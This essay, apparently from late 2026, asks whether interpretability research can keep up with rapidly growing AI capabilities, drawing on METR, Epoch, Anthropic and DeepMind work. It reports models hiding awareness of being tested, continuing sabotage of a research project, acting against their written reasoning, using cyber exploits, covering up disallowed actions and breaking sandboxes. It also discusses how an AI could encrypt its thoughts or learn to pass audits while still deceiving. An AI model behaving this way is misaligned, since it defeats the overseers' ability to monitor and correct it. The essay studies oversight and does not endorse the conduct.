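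In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) updated METR's measurements using much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on reporting by The Information, says that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles every 3.6 months. Models did worse on tasks where success depends on judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

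The second measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score and is produced by the research organisation Epoch AI. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since taken the top two places. According to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the best score has grown by 14 points a year since late 2024 by Epoch's estimate, and by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 by OpenAI's internal version.

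These points can be roughly converted into task lengths. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, and at 16.4 points, every 3.7 months. Both are close to METR's figures but don't independently confirm them, because the rule comes from the models that METR tested.

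### How much the capability measures can support

Naam cites the rule to criticise such extrapolations. Using data from inside two companies, he calculates that AI agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on the index were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times paid people who are new to each problem, as a freelance contractor would be, while someone already familiar with a project could be up to ten times faster.

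Performance on real work is still rising quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

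Progress may also have sped up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR, after an 11-week investigation at Anthropic, estimated that the company's own version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Naam attributes much of the increase to Anthropic catching up with its competitors. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, and cautions that other abilities may not have sped up.

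A more basic objection, from Lewis (2026) in *General capability*, is that nobody has shown that an extra point on a capability scale always means the same increase in ability, as an extra degree Celsius does for temperature. A higher score usually shows that one model is better than another, but not how much better. If he is right, even the speed of capability growth is known only relative to a chosen set of tests.

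### From a model's release to its study

Advances in reading world models are easier to date than to measure. The table lists the main results on language models and the time between each model's release and the study's publication.

| Study published | What researchers read | Model | Model released | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | The circuit for indirect objects | GPT-2 | 2019 | Over 3 years |
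| October 2023 | Features from a sparse autoencoder | A one-layer transformer | Built for research | None |
| May 2024 | Millions of features | Claude 3 Sonnet | March 2024 | 2 months |
| March 2025 | Traced circuits | Claude 3.5 Haiku | October 2024 | 5 months |
| May 2026 | Descriptions in sentences | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3 months |
| July 2026 | Words in the J-space | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 9 months |
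| October 2026 | The main job of most neurons | Qwen3-32B | April 2025 | 18 months |

Anthropic moved fastest with sparse autoencoders. It published its work on a one-layer transformer in its online journal, Transformer Circuits Thread, in October 2023, and had applied the method to a commercial model seven months later. Lags in reading models became much shorter once the companies that build large models began to study them, but the lags haven't steadily shrunk since.

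Even a short lag matters when capabilities grow this quickly. If the horizon of the best models doubles every four months, then during a lag of L months it grows by a factor of

2^(L/4)

The factor is about 1.4 for Claude 3 Sonnet, nearly 5 for the J-space study, and about 23 for Qwen3-32B. These factors compare the best models at the two dates, so they understate the gap for Qwen3-32B, which wasn't the most capable model even when it came out.

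Reading lags behind capabilities by less for a company's own staff than publication dates suggest. Anthropic's researchers read activations while testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in September 2025. *Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Anthropic's Coding Legacy* reports that they concluded the model represented being tested even when it wrote nothing about it. They used similar methods before releasing Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. For Claude Mythos 5.2, which came out on 9 November 2026 according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026), the company again used interpretability research, along with monitoring during training and tests by outside groups.

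How quickly researchers can apply a method to a new model depends on what they must rebuild. They must train sparse autoencoders, transcoders and natural language autoencoders again for each model, while the Jacobian lens needs only a table averaged over some ordinary text. This may be why Neel Nanda's team could replicate the J-space results on an open model in time for Anthropic to publish the team's commentary with the paper.

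Outsiders start further behind than a company's own researchers because they can't read the activations of its commercial models unless it invites them as testers. They also may not know which models exist. METR's investigation found three unreleased models at Anthropic that had finished training between July and October 2026. People who study only public models may therefore lag further behind the best systems than the table suggests.

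For Anthropic, the delay in applying interpretability methods to new models is no longer the main obstacle, because its auditors can read some of a model's activations before anyone else uses the model. It is harder to determine how much of the model those readings cover, and dates don't measure this.

### Why there is no ratio of the two speeds

A measure of reading could count several things, and each would give a different speed:

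- By the number of features found, progress was enormous between October 2023 and May 2024. But a larger dictionary isn't necessarily a better one, since many of its features may hardly ever activate.
- By the share of neurons with a description, reading of GPT-2 XL rose steeply between 2023 and 2026. This is a rare case where researchers returned to the same network, but they also changed the criterion for success.
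- By the size of the largest language model in which researchers have read anything useful, reading has kept up with Anthropic's commercial releases.
- By the size of the largest network that people fully understand, reading has hardly begun, since the Alignment Research Center's successes have at most a few dozen weights.

METR can run a new model on old tasks and compare its results with those of earlier models. Interpretability researchers mostly change the model, the method and the test at once from one study to the next. For example, a success rate for swapping concepts in one model can't be compared with the share of a neuron's effect that a description recovers in another.

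Researchers could use a common test to measure, for example, the share of hidden faults that auditors find in each new model with the best current tools. They could then express progress in interpretability in percentage points a year. The ratio of that progress to growth in capabilities still wouldn't be meaningful, because a doubling of task length and a ten-point gain in an audit have no common unit. The important comparison would be between the date when audits become reliable enough and the date when models become dangerous enough to need them.

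### Are stronger models easier to read?

Some evidence suggests that models become easier to read as they become more capable, which would let researchers keep up without becoming much faster. A paper published in *Science* in February 2026 found that editing activations steered the behaviour of newer and larger language models more effectively. Swapping one unspoken concept for another also worked more often in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 than in the smaller Haiku 4.5. When Cammarata trained image classifiers of different sizes, the larger ones had neurons for narrower concepts.

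These results fit the rising part of the curve that Hubinger attributed to Olah, where models become clearer as their capabilities increase, up to about human level. But steering a model requires much less understanding than reading it, since a researcher can steer it without knowing the mechanism. A larger model also contains more to read, so the share that people have read could fall even as each part becomes clearer.

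### More reasoning without words

Models have also become harder to oversee through their written reasoning. When a model solves a problem by writing out its steps, called a chain of thought, people can read those steps without interpretability tools. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier models could. OpenAI reports lower monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, meaning that its written reasoning is less useful for catching misbehaviour.

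*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses 43 benchmarks to measure how METR's time horizon has grown for models that must answer without a chain of thought. Models like GPT-5.5 had a 50% chance of correctly answering questions that take people about three minutes, and this horizon had doubled roughly every year since 2019. At that rate, it would reach one hour after about 4.3 doublings, or a little over four years.

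The ordinary horizon doubles every four months, so it grows eightfold in a year, while the unwritten horizon only doubles. If these trends continue, models would rely more and more on written steps for their longest tasks, which should leave people something to read. But the two measures use different tasks, and a model may need only a few minutes' worth of unwritten reasoning to decide to hide something.

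The trend may also have changed with the newest models. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* calls it "extremely concerning" and warns that, together with better long-term planning, it might soon make oversight effectively impossible. The estimate is uncertain because few of the benchmarks contain long problems. To fill the gap, the analysis adds imaginary benchmarks with problems that take 2 to 96 hours and assumes Astra would fail all of them.

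A model's written reasoning may not match its actions. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* summarises an Anthropic test of whether models would continue a series of actions that had begun to undermine a research project. The final version of Mythos Preview did so in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6. When Mythos Preview continued, its actions were also much more likely to depart from its written reasoning.

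Reading a model's activations can recover some of what its written reasoning leaves out. *Claude Mythos Preview hides its reasoning*, by akulakov, reports that in about 29% of test sessions the model represented being tested without saying so, which auditors who relied on the written reasoning would have missed. The later Mythos 5.2 said it suspected it was being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

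The activations of stronger models may be easier to interpret while their written reasoning becomes less informative. People would then need interpretability to learn what they could previously learn by reading a transcript. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests its alignment methods, wrote in September 2026 that auditing was becoming "really hard". VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, quote him as calling for new techniques, such as ones based on interpretability, "if we want to keep up".

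### Amodei's forecasts after nineteen months

In April 2025, Amodei said he would "bet strongly" that interpretability, on its trajectory at the time, would become a reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, which he called an "MRI for AI". He also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

By late November 2026, the second forecast was unresolved. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said GPT-6 Astra could qualify as artificial general intelligence. But OpenAI's researchers still supplied most of the key ideas behind its newest models, and the best models still failed METR's tests of judgment and Epoch's trial of ordinary work. Those failures count against calling the models a "country of geniuses". However, METR also found that Anthropic had made about two years of progress in one year,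 which is a reason not to rule out 2027.

The first forecast can't be proved wrong before 2030. Since Amodei's essay, researchers have gained methods it didn't mention, including descriptions in sentences and the Jacobian lens, and auditors have used some of them on new models. These methods are still far from giving a reliable diagnosis. In the auditing game with a planted motive, even agents with a natural language autoencoder usually failed. Amodei's nearer goal, to detect most model problems by 2027, looks much less likely to be met than the longer forecast.

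The forecasts implied a gap. The earliest date for the MRI was five years from April 2025, which is April 2030. Amodei thought the most powerful systems could be built as early as the end of 2027, more than two years before that. He hoped that export controls on chips could give democratic countries a lead of one or two years, part of which they could spend on improving interpretability before building those systems. Even if they spent the full two years, the MRI would still arrive about three months late for systems that could have been built at the end of 2027. If the systems become possible later than that, the gap could be smaller, or there could be none.

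## Whether understanding can arrive in time: the arguments premise by premise

Amodei's 2025 forecasts implied a gap of about 27 months between the earliest very powerful systems and the earliest reliable tools for reading them. He hoped that people could narrow it. A more pessimistic argument concludes that people will build such systems before they can make them safe. It has four premises:

1. Very powerful AI systems are only a few years away.
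2. Making them safe requires a nearly complete understanding of how they work.
3. Researchers will need longer than a few years to reach that understanding.
4. Nothing will close the gap.

The argument works only if all four premises are true. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance of being true if the earlier ones are true should give all four together about a 41% chance (0.8⁴). Researchers disagree about which premise is weakest. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, for example, doubts that near-complete understanding will come soon but denies that safety depends on it.

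### How soon powerful systems might arrive

Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that AI was surpassing people in one domain after another. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled in speed supports an early date, especially since the company's own models caused much of the increase. If models speed up the building of better models, forecasts based on past trends could put the date too late. But outsiders can't fully check the estimate, because Anthropic withheld most of the material behind it as commercially sensitive, according to the Russian news report *Anthropic отложила обучение своей следующей ИИ-модели* (2026). The best models' failures on tests of judgment and ordinary office work also leave room for a later date.

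Google DeepMind's team thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI) within two to five years is likely enough that it especially values research that would be useful by then, though it doesn't assume AGI is that close. It reasons that the cases where AGI arrives soon are the most important to influence. Even if AGI were 20 years away, the team would favour research with quick feedback, because it thinks long-term progress usually comes in shorter steps.

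Others draw the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. One comment on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao's defence of the field's larger aims, argues that AGI is plausibly more than a few years away. If so, a research programme that needs ten years could still finish in time. A person's view of how close powerful systems are therefore doesn't settle whether they worry about the argument or want some people to work on slower projects.

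### Whether partial understanding is enough

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. It now starts with a problem it expects to matter for advanced AI and finds a proxy task for it on a current model. Then it tries simple methods, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, or probing and steering its activations. The team develops a new method only if these fail. Its researchers can still follow their curiosity, but they aim to stop after two weeks and look for a task that would confirm what they think they have learned.

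The team's leading example is the edit to Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations that made the model less able to recognise it was being tested and raised its measured misalignment from 0% to roughly 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple edit, although researchers had spent years developing them, partly in the hope of finding cleaner directions. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, says the field's pursuit of near-complete understanding was basically useless for this problem. He adds that researchers couldn't have studied the problem a year earlier, because models didn't yet show the behaviour clearly enough.

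The example shows that partial understanding can make a compromised safety test useful again, but not that the test's result is then accurate. The edit only partly removed Sonnet's recognition that it was being tested, so the true rate could be higher than 8%. The edit could also have caused some of the misbehaviour as a side effect. The DeepMind team calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty of these experiments.

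Whether safety requires near-complete understanding therefore depends on what "safe" means. Partial understanding can clearly reduce the risk from a model, even though it can't rule out a hidden fault. Most engineers accept some remaining risk and use several safeguards. Suppose three safeguards each miss 20% of dangerous models. If their failures are independent, all three miss only

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

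or 0.8% of them. But if the models that fool one safeguard fool the others too, all three together still miss 20%. A model that recognises tests and behaves well during them could make several safeguards fail together. The case for partial understanding is therefore strongest for systems that can't yet do this reliably.

### Gao's case for full understanding

Gao compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values. Each experiment gives only a little information, and the resulting picture can be misleading. With a debugger, a programmer can watch the whole program run and may suddenly discover several wrong assumptions. Gao expects full understanding to help in a similar way when two explanations predict the same outward behaviour, for example if a scheming model behaved exactly like an honest one.

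Gao also argues that AGI will probably look very different from today's models, so a safety method may stop working without warning if nobody knows why it works. People who fix software by switching settings until a fault disappears often find that it comes back. Someone who knows the cause can better predict which changes would break the fix. Gao thinks many pragmatic methods will certainly fail at some point, and that their users are hoping they last long enough.

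The Sonnet example is consistent with both sides' arguments. The edit worked on the model that needed it, which is what the DeepMind team wanted. But since nobody fully understood why it worked, nobody can say how capable a model would have to be before the edit stopped working.

A supporter of Gao's view adds that pragmatic methods can undermine themselves. Suppose developers find a signal of deceptive thoughts and train a model until the signal disappears. The training rewards the model equally whether it has stopped deceiving people or its deception no longer produces the signal. Developers can reduce this problem by using the signal only to choose between training methods, though this still favours methods whose faults the signal misses. With a fuller understanding of the model, they could find the cause of the deception and correct it directly.

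The most detailed reply to Gao in the same discussion is about what full understanding would mean. The goal would be unattainable if it required one person to be able to answer any question about an AI without handing the question to another system. The world is very detailed, and the AI absorbs too much of that detail for any person to hold.

Gao could relax the goal and let the person study the relevant part of the network for as long as each question requires. If the question is whether a model would report a security flaw it found in its own software, the person might trace the circuit that normally makes the model report such flaws. But a component elsewhere might switch that circuit off in rare cases. To be certain of the answer, the person would have to show that no such component exists, which would again require accounting for the whole network.

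Gao could relax the goal further and ask for good evidence instead of certainty. The commenter used to be more optimistic about this but now thinks that real networks make it hard. One obstacle is self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate when a researcher disables one. Suppose a component adds 3 to an answer's score, and a backup adds 2 only when that component is disabled. Disabling the component lowers the score by 1, so the experiment misses two-thirds of the component's normal contribution. Another is negative heads, which are attention heads that lower the score of an answer that other heads support.

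The commenter says it isn't clear by this stage how the ambitious goal differs from the pragmatic one, but still wants people to pursue most of the research Gao describes, partly because it is more likely to apply to very different systems. The two therefore disagree less in practice than it first seems. Gao argues for keeping a difficult goal because achieving it would be so valuable, and he concedes that full understanding may be impossible.

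A commenter on Google DeepMind's post also objects to the pragmatic attitude more generally, criticizing a "marginalist mindset" in AI safety in which large parts of the field don't try to solve the central problem. The commenter says this criticism is mainly about other groups, but that some pragmatic interpretability could have the same problem. Many small improvements could reduce the risk from current models without ever producing a method that works on much more powerful ones.

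### Anthropic changes its priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team was long the best-known group working towards a full account of large models. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year. It had concentrated on breaking models into interpretable components and describing how these work together. It now gives more weight to research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

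One reason is that models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic therefore wants monitors that read activations to catch problems that a model's words don't reveal. Another reason is that Claude and other systems have used cyber exploits against real people and systems, and have tried to cover up disallowed actions. To investigate these incidents, people need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted and what in its situation led to the decision.

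The team is still doing some basic research on model cognition and generalization (how what a model learns in training carries over to new situations). This includes new work on describing a model's thinking at different levels of abstraction, without always starting from the smallest components. The generalization research is also meant to help Anthropic predict how future training will affect a model's alignment.

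The two companies' changes provide different evidence about whether full understanding is possible. Google DeepMind says it was disappointed by the progress of ambitious research, both its own and other people's. Lindsey stresses how much Anthropic needs interpretability for its present safety work. A company could reasonably move researchers to an urgent problem even if it still expected the older programme to succeed. But the move leaves fewer people working on that programme, which would delay near-complete understanding.

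### Whether near-complete understanding is far off

Google DeepMind's team gives several reasons for thinking that near-complete reverse-engineering is still far out of reach:

- A network may spread overlapping features across several layers, which makes them harder to separate than features within one layer.
- Sparse autoencoders and similar methods still leave a substantial error, and the team sees no sign that it will go away.
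- Self-repair makes the results of interventions hard to interpret.
- Networks designed to be readable show no sign of becoming cheap enough for the most capable models.
- Modern models write long answers, hold conversations and use tools, so an explanation has to cover many steps that depend on each other.

Small errors add up quickly over many steps. If an explanation predicts each step correctly 99.9% of the time, and its errors are independent, it has only about a 37% chance of predicting all of 1,000 steps correctly (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). A researcher might not need every prediction to be right, but a single error can matter a great deal if it falls on the step where the model decides whether to run a dangerous command.

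Cammarata challenges the first two reasons in his essay on neurons. He thinks researchers can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of weights, and that the outlook for interpretability may be far better than he had feared. Reading neurons directly would also avoid an autoencoder's errors. But knowing what each neuron does wouldn't remove self-repair or shorten a model's chain of actions. His critics' point about combinations of neurons also applies, because a long task involves combinations at every step.

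Gao thinks that developing better measures of interpretability, and steadily improving results on them, could produce a fully readable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018. Researchers might then find patterns that recur throughout the network and use them to make a readable GPT-2 more efficiently. One commenter would start with even simpler models, fully understanding those with one layer before moving to two and then four. This progress would be easy to recognise, but GPT-1 is already eight years old, and these plans give no dates for reaching the best models.

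There may also be no single explanation to find. A mathematician commenting on Gao's essay asks whether researchers might be able to explain a network on each small region of its data, yet have no one explanation that holds for every region. The taxi networks, which followed no single consistent map, may be an example. To explain such a network, researchers would need both the local explanations and a way to tell which one applies.

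Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, reject the bottom-up approach of explaining a network by starting from its neurons and circuits. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, a survey page on this research, lists their essay among the main critiques. They argue that large AI models are complex systems, like the weather or a brain, whose behaviour arises from so many interacting parts that studying the parts one by one may explain little about the whole. They also doubt that anyone could compress a terabyte-sized model into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp.

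Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to work from the top down. They favor representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty, then monitor or change those patterns. Meteorologists similarly predict storms from pressure and temperature without following individual molecules. The edit to Sonnet 4.5 was much the same kind of intervention, so it supports Hendrycks and Hiscott's view as well as the DeepMind team's.

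The comparison with weather has limits. An interpretability researcher can copy a network, change one part and run it again as often as the computing budget allows, which a meteorologist can't do with the atmosphere. Trained networks may also have a more orderly structure than weather, as the Othello board and the circuits in weight-sparse transformers suggest. Top-down methods face a version of the problem that worries Gao, because a pattern that correlates with honesty in today's models may not do so in a model that has reason to hide its dishonesty.

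The value of delaying the construction of powerful systems depends on whether full understanding would come late or never. If researchers needed ten more years, a delay could give them that time. If Hendrycks and Hiscott are right that full understanding is out of reach, a delay would help only if researchers used it to develop other safeguards.

### Whether AI can speed up the research

AI agents can do some of this work. Cammarata wants them to run experiments on neurons and circuits at very large scale, and in the paper by Tigges and colleagues, agents wrote the neuron descriptions. Google DeepMind's team says researchers have already made some investigations systematic enough for agents to carry out.

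The quality of this work depends heavily on whether someone can check it without trusting the agent. An agent that describes a neuron predicts when the neuron will fire, and a program can compare that prediction with the real activations, so a false description should fail even if it sounds convincing. An agent's claim that a model has no hidden goal is much harder to check, because no known measurement would settle it. Agents have also done poorly at open-ended auditing, both in *AuditBench* and in the game with a planted motive.

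The time needed for human checking puts a limit on how much agents can help. If people must do a share q of the work and agents do the rest s times as fast, the whole programme speeds up by

1 / (q + (1 − q) / s)

If people do 20% of the research and agents do the other 80% ten times as fast, ten years of research would take 2.8 years, a speedup of about 3.6 times. Even with infinitely fast agents it would take two years, because the human share would take as long as before.

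AI companies also use agents to build more capable models. If powerful systems were three years away without agents, a programme of 2.8 years would finish just in time. But if agents also doubled the speed of capability research, those systems would arrive in a year and a half, and the programme would be late again. So automation closes the gap only if it speeds up interpretability more than it speeds up capabilities. One reason to expect this is that many interpretability experiments are short and a computer can score their results. But companies earn money more directly from better models than from better explanations of them.

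If only the agents understood the network in detail, people would have to trust the agents' answers. That would be risky if the agents were copies of the model under study or had learned from similar data, because they might share its faults. Using several unrelated models could help if they didn't all make the same mistakes.

### Whether money and staff would help

The field is small enough that a few hires could make a difference. Shallow Review estimates that between 100 and 200 people work full-time on reverse-engineering networks. For comparison, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical employees to safety projects and is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders.

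Adding 100 people to the reverse-engineering effort would increase its staff by 50% to 100%, which at best would shorten a ten-year programme to between five and about seven years. The time saved would probably be smaller, since new staff need training and some research has to happen in sequence. Anthropic's announcement also doesn't mean that 100 more people will study circuits, because the company is dividing its people among alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards.

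More money can help where computing power is the main limit, for example by paying for natural language autoencoders at many more layers or for larger weight-sparse models. But a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train as an equally capable dense one, so a company that spent ten times the normal amount would have only a tenth to a hundredth of what it needed. More money also doesn't help researchers choose among explanations that all pass the same test.

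### Whether development could slow down

Developers could also give researchers more time by slowing down. In 2025, Amodei saw export controls on chips as a way to gain this time. He went further in a September 2026 essay, which *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes as a call for a slowdown. He proposed that AI companies give independent evaluators access like an employee's, and that democratic governments and industry control the pace of AI together. The United States would also coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

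He followed this in November by proposing laws and describing steps that Anthropic was already taking. The company delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage from the essay stating that the delay was mainly meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

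The six-week delay is short compared with the time that interpretability may need. The earliest dates in his 2025 forecasts are 27 months apart, which is nearly 20 times as long. The delay also doesn't stop all progress on capabilities. According to *Anthropic отложила обучение своей следующей ИИ-модели*, the company is continuing small-scale internal research and expects this to make up for some of the lost time.

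A company can delay without falling behind only as long as its lead lasts, and that lead seems shorter than Amodei had hoped. He now writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) argues that Anthropic is likely to have less than a month of lead to use for alignment research when it matters most. CA23 thinks Anthropic plans to race to the most capable AI it can control and only then pause, which would leave the hardest research until the end.

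Laws that applied to every company would avoid part of this problem. Amodei proposes that developers should have to pause training or deployment when a model reaches certain capability thresholds and the matching safeguards aren't ready. In principle, such a rule could close a gap of any length, because developers would have to wait until the safeguards were ready. But lawmakers would have to define "ready", and there is no agreement yet on how reliable an internal audit would need to be. The rule would also apply only in the countries that adopted it.

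A separate proposal targets recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model helps to build a better one. It would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to speed up the development of its successors. Even if training took no time, this would allow at most about four to six such generations a year. For now, Anthropic is committing only to try a two-week wait, which would allow up to 26. Even 60 days would be tight for interpretability researchers, since the quickest of Anthropic's published studies of its commercial models appeared two months after the model's release.

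Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety organisation, called both the two-week wait and the proposed law too weak to stop a sharp acceleration. Charlie Bullock of LawAI pointed out that Anthropic had previously lobbied against broad preventive restrictions on AI. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post was more favourable, noting that moving researchers from capabilities to safety is a sacrifice beyond the delay itself. Mathur reports that Anthropic is also assessing how easily major new algorithms can be monitored before it uses them in training. If it rejected designs that were hard to read, it would keep some of the gap between capability and readability from opening.

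Amodei opposes stopping altogether, which he considers infeasible and undesirable. He wants to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

### If the tools arrive but the system is smarter

Amodei's belief that people can build AI safely rests partly on how well they can look inside it, along with careful training and a willingness to hold a model back. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls this the "operational excellence theory of alignment" and complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Someone who shares this doubt could accept that interpretability will improve quickly and still expect it to fail on systems smarter than people.

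One commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* warns that, in the worst case, such a system could encrypt its thoughts and pass every evaluation, leaving overseers with nothing to see. An encrypted plan would still have to affect the AI's actions, so a complete account of the network would include the steps that decode it. But a tool that only translated activations into words might return harmless-sounding text. This possibility makes partial understanding look less adequate and strengthens Gao's case, but also makes full understanding harder to reach.

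A smarter system might also have honest reasons that people can't follow. An accurate translation of its thinking could contain concepts that take years to learn, or an argument too long for anyone to check. AlphaZero's chess ideas were difficult even for world champions, even though they could see which moves won. People deciding whether to let an AI redesign a power grid might have no comparable way to tell a good plan from a dangerous one.

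Finally, finding a fault doesn't fix it. Suppose an audit correctly shows that a new model intends to deceive its developers. They can refuse to release it, but they still need to know how to train a model without that intention. If they retrain until the audit finds nothing, they may get a model that still intends to deceive them but passes the audit. They would also have to keep the faulty model unused while competitors released theirs, and no interpretability tool can make a company do that.
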